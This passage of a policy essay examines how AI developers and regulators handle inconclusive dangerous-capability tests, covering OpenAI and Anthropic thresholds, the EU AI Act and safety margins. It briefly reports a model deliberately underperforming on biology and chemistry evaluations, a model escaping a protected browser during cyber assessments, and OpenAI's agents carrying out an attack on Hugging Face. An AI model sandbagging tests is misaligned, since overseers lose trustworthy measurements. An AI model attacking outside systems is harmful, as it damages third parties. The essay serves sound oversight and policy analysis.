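| Anthropic's policy, as of May 2025 | Anthropic | The model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold | Stronger safeguards apply | Not explicitly, though Anthropic mentioned the difficulty of testing |
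| EU AI Act | The developer, once training passes a set amount of computing | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | The extra duties apply | No, because computing sets off the rule |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer that signs it | Acceptable risk, after allowing for a safety margin | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead | Yes |

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development.

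The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI therefore produces most of the evidence and judges whether it is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. An outsider can't use the framework to predict which rating a score would lead to.

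In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry, even though the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that a series of small improvements could together move a model past the threshold.

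ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 on 15 difficult virology questions, and it scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

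Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but still thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 the following month. This argument depends on how bad a mistake would be, which a capability test doesn't measure.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity, to GPT-5.3-Codex. To explain the rating, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) looks at past attacks that caused severe harm and says each required three skills: finding useful weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI tested each skill separately and set a warning level for each test, which it calls a canary threshold.

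GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, at exploiting weaknesses in web applications (90% against 87%), and no better at capture-the-flag exercises. The largest difference was on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed 8. A scenario counted as complete if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

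OpenAI considers passing the three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and clutter of real ones. It concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model was High and applied the safeguards. Other evidence suggested a lower rating. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, tested the model on a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them.

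OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon left out the uncertainty in a post calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. An official who read only that post would think OpenAI had established that the model had the capability, when OpenAI had decided to act as if it did.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, citing strong preliminary results and expert assessments. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)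 that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

More testing settled the question, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical on positive evidence in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

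OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. The inconclusive result in August led it to delay parts of the project by several weeks and then release the model with limits on the most advanced cyber capabilities.

It is also hard to check how much a High rating changes what a developer does. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* argues that the security standard the rating requires is vague, and that outsiders would find it almost impossible to disprove a claim to have met it. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer has less force if nobody else can check what the developer did after failing to meet that burden.

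In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By 18 November, it had introduced safety cases, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These changes put more of the burden of proof on the teams that want to go ahead, but much of the new evidence is about whether a model behaves well and stays contained, rather than about the limits of its capabilities.

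### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's policy in 2025 came closest to an explicit default rule for unresolved cases. The company had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold and also, as Anthropic explained, if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Under that rule, a developer can't assume a model is far enough below the threshold just because the question is unsettled.

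The rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make a model harder to misuse for weapons and harder to steal. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

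Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives several reasons for acting anyway. Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and wanted to start improving them. It added that dangerous capabilities are inherently hard to test for, and that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets close to it.

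That last reason resembles the argument from weak elicitation but is broader. A test can be inconclusive because the evaluators missed something or because nobody knows how well a good score on paper predicts success in a laboratory. Anthropic didn't say that better prompts or tools might have revealed more. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the ASL-3 protections, because that model had improved less.

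Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and could drop the protections later if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This confused even some interested readers. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter wondered how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company merely treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the first description means the company has found that the model reached the threshold, while the second leaves that undecided.

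In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy, which had required it to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The new version drops that requirement and relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the decision now also depends on what other companies are doing, the same inconclusive evidence could lead to a pause one year and not the next.

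Anthropic's 2026 findings on weapons show how much a reported result depends on where the threshold lies. In February, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help some state weapons programmes. In June, it went further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, acknowledging that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are compatible because a model can greatly help experts without enabling a new kind of weapon. But an official told only that the threshold was not crossed would not learn that the model could significantly help such attackers, which is the more important half of the finding.

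### European and Illinois law

The EU's AI Act avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting scores by starting with the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the category of systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft.

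The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments not sufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the extra duties apply. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must produce the evidence and loses if that evidence is inconclusive.

The presumption does not depend on weak elicitation and would be the same if every capability test were perfect. Weak elicitation could matter in a rebuttal, though, because low benchmark scores alone would be weak evidence of low capability. Scores that stayed low in a sensitivity test would be more convincing.

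A developer that fails to rebut the presumption also faces modest consequences. The Act doesn't ban models with systemic risk, so the developer can still sell its model if it carries out the extra duties. That makes the rule easier to defend than one that would keep a model off the market until its developer proved it harmless.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. They can adjust the computing used at test time, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and train the model further. Their elicitation has to match what realistic attackers could manage, as well as the tools that ordinary users will have. The Code thus ties elicitation to particular attackers, as Google DeepMind's researchers and Zhang recommend, and doesn't require the highest score that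 anyone could ever reach.

Signatories also have to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin below it. The Code lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties that the margin should cover, along with safeguards that might fail and later improvements in capability. If the risk isn't acceptable once the margin is included, the developer must reduce it before continuing. Of the rules discussed here, only this one makes weak elicitation in general a reason for more caution.

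Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits. How far an audit shifts the burden of proof depends on what the auditor has to confirm. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy could approve a weak test that the company ran as planned. To confirm that the model is below a threshold, an auditor needs access to the model, time to try other methods, and a rule for what to write if the evidence is inconclusive. An official assessing any audit requirement should find out which of these the auditor must do.

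### Claims of safety that rest on weak tests

These rules work only if developers test their models seriously, and critics of the companies' reports argue that they often haven't. In the best-known example, Anthropic tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Sonnet 3.6, on a subset of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The model scored 0.21, but METR had already got 0.51 from it on the same tasks.

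Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 in the company's own test. Changing the tester therefore changed the score about ten times as much as changing the model did.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is the better guide to what researchers could get from the model, since they can often tell which attempt is best.

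Critics also complain that companies don't explain how a score leads to a conclusion. OpenAI's o3 did well compared with experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI described its models as only close to the High threshold and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 as a researcher relied partly on a staff survey, in which a majority had to think the model could not replace a junior researcher. That condition could be met even if a quarter of the staff thought the model could replace one.

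A poor explanation doesn't make a conclusion wrong. The critic who objected to the survey basically agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was below the thresholds, but relied on other evidence, such as METR's time horizons. Some scores were also too high. OpenAI originally reported 43% for o3 on the laboratory-procedure questions, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to remove contaminated results, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

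The companies' later documents address some of the criticism. The GPT-5.3-Codex card explains why OpenAI chose its three cyber tests, what each one leaves out and why passing them isn't proof. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't make the model look less capable. Irregular's testers resumed runs in which the model gave up early, which deals with one of the simplest causes of a low score.

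Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes industry practices, treats proper elicitation as a condition for a valid result. It also describes a common shortcut, in which a developer shows that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. This works well if the old model was tested thoroughly and the new one is tested the same way, but less well if the new model makes better use of extra effort. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often gained more from large token budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can understate their lead.

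### Safety margins

A safety margin lets a developer act before a test shows that a model has reached the dangerous level. Let T be the score at which a model would need safeguards, S the score it achieved and m the margin. The developer adds safeguards if

S + m ≥ T.

Suppose the threshold T is 75% and a model scores 58%. A sensitivity test raised the score by 12 points, and the evaluators allow 5 more for methods they didn't try. Adding this 17-point margin brings the total to 75%, so the developer adds safeguards without anyone having to prove that the model could or couldn't reach 75%.

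Some existing company practices also build in a margin. OpenAI sets its canary thresholds at a level that a model can pass without being dangerous. Anthropic used to require that a model be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, without specifying how far. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes, which adds a margin equal to the share of questions the model refused. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and refuses 30%, OpenAI treats its score as 90%, the most it could have scored if it had answered everything.

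OpenAI's framework also has a rule for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Under this rule, the company should either find a way to overcome the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in those subjects, so the finding didn't change that rating.

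Choosing the size of a margin is the difficult part. METR's 2024 experiment on further training was one attempt to estimate it, but no single figure suits every test. Evaluators should therefore base the margin on a sensitivity test of the same model and tasks, and settle the method before they see the result, so that nobody can shrink the margin to make a model pass.

A margin also stops being useful once models score close to the maximum. If every new model gets 95% on a test with a threshold of 75%, they all pass the threshold with or without the margin, and the developer needs a harder test. A large margin puts safeguards on harmless models and inconveniences their users. The right size depends partly on how serious that inconvenience is compared with the harm from missing a dangerous model, so officials should help set it.

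### Whether lower-bound wording led to the safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. Their own documents don't support the claim that they did so because scores were described as lower bounds.

The ChatGPT agent card described OpenAI's evaluations in general as a lower bound, and repeated for the capture-the-flag exercises that better scaffolds or elicitation could substantially raise the results. OpenAI rated the model High in biology but kept it below High in cybersecurity, where its results were similar to o3's. The warning alone did not shift the burden of proof, since it applied to both areas and only one was rated High. The ratings differed because OpenAI thought its models were already close to the threshold in biology.

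In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI could not rule out the High level in cybersecurity, where the model had passed every test. But it did rule out High for AI self-improvement, where the threshold is the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. The model had performed close to its predecessor on one test and slightly below it on another, which scored single attempts at only 20 problems. OpenAI accepted these weak results as evidence that the capability was absent, although more attempts might have raised the scores.

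The companies have therefore applied precaution mostly to models that scored well. When OpenAI wrote "cannot rule out" about GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, it meant that a strong score might reflect a dangerous capability. The argument from lower bounds concerns models that scored poorly but might have done better with more effort. OpenAI has generally not required the extra safeguards for such models, so the burden of proof has stayed with anyone who thinks the test missed something.

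Other explanations for the safeguards fit the evidence better. One is that the models were improving. In late 2025, OpenAI expected its models to cross the High cyber threshold soon, and it would have been odd to ignore strong results a few months later. Another is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack alongside the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in OpenAI's research. Astra was not involved in the attack, but the incident would have made any company more careful.

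Safeguards are also much less burdensome than holding back a model. The official described earlier has a 10% threshold for restricting a model because she treats a wrong release as nine times as bad as a wrong restriction. If safeguards were a tenth as burdensome as blocking and prevented all the harm, her threshold for requiring them would be about 1%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 9) ≈ 0.011. If they prevented only half the harm, it would be about 2%. Companies facing a similar choice would add safeguards on fairly weak evidence, however the evaluators worded their findings. Anthropic had another reason to add them because it had already prepared its protections and wanted experience using them.

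Reputation may also have mattered. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and presented this as a model for other developers. A company that expects such praise, or blame if something goes wrong, has a reason to be cautious that has little to do with elicitation.

The EU Code of Practice is the best evidence that concern about elicitation can influence a rule, because it requires developers' safety margins to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. But that requirement addresses a known weakness in testing and doesn't depend on anyone calling the scores a "lower bound". To find out whether the phrase itself changes decisions, researchers could give officials identical test results with and without it and compare the safeguards they choose.
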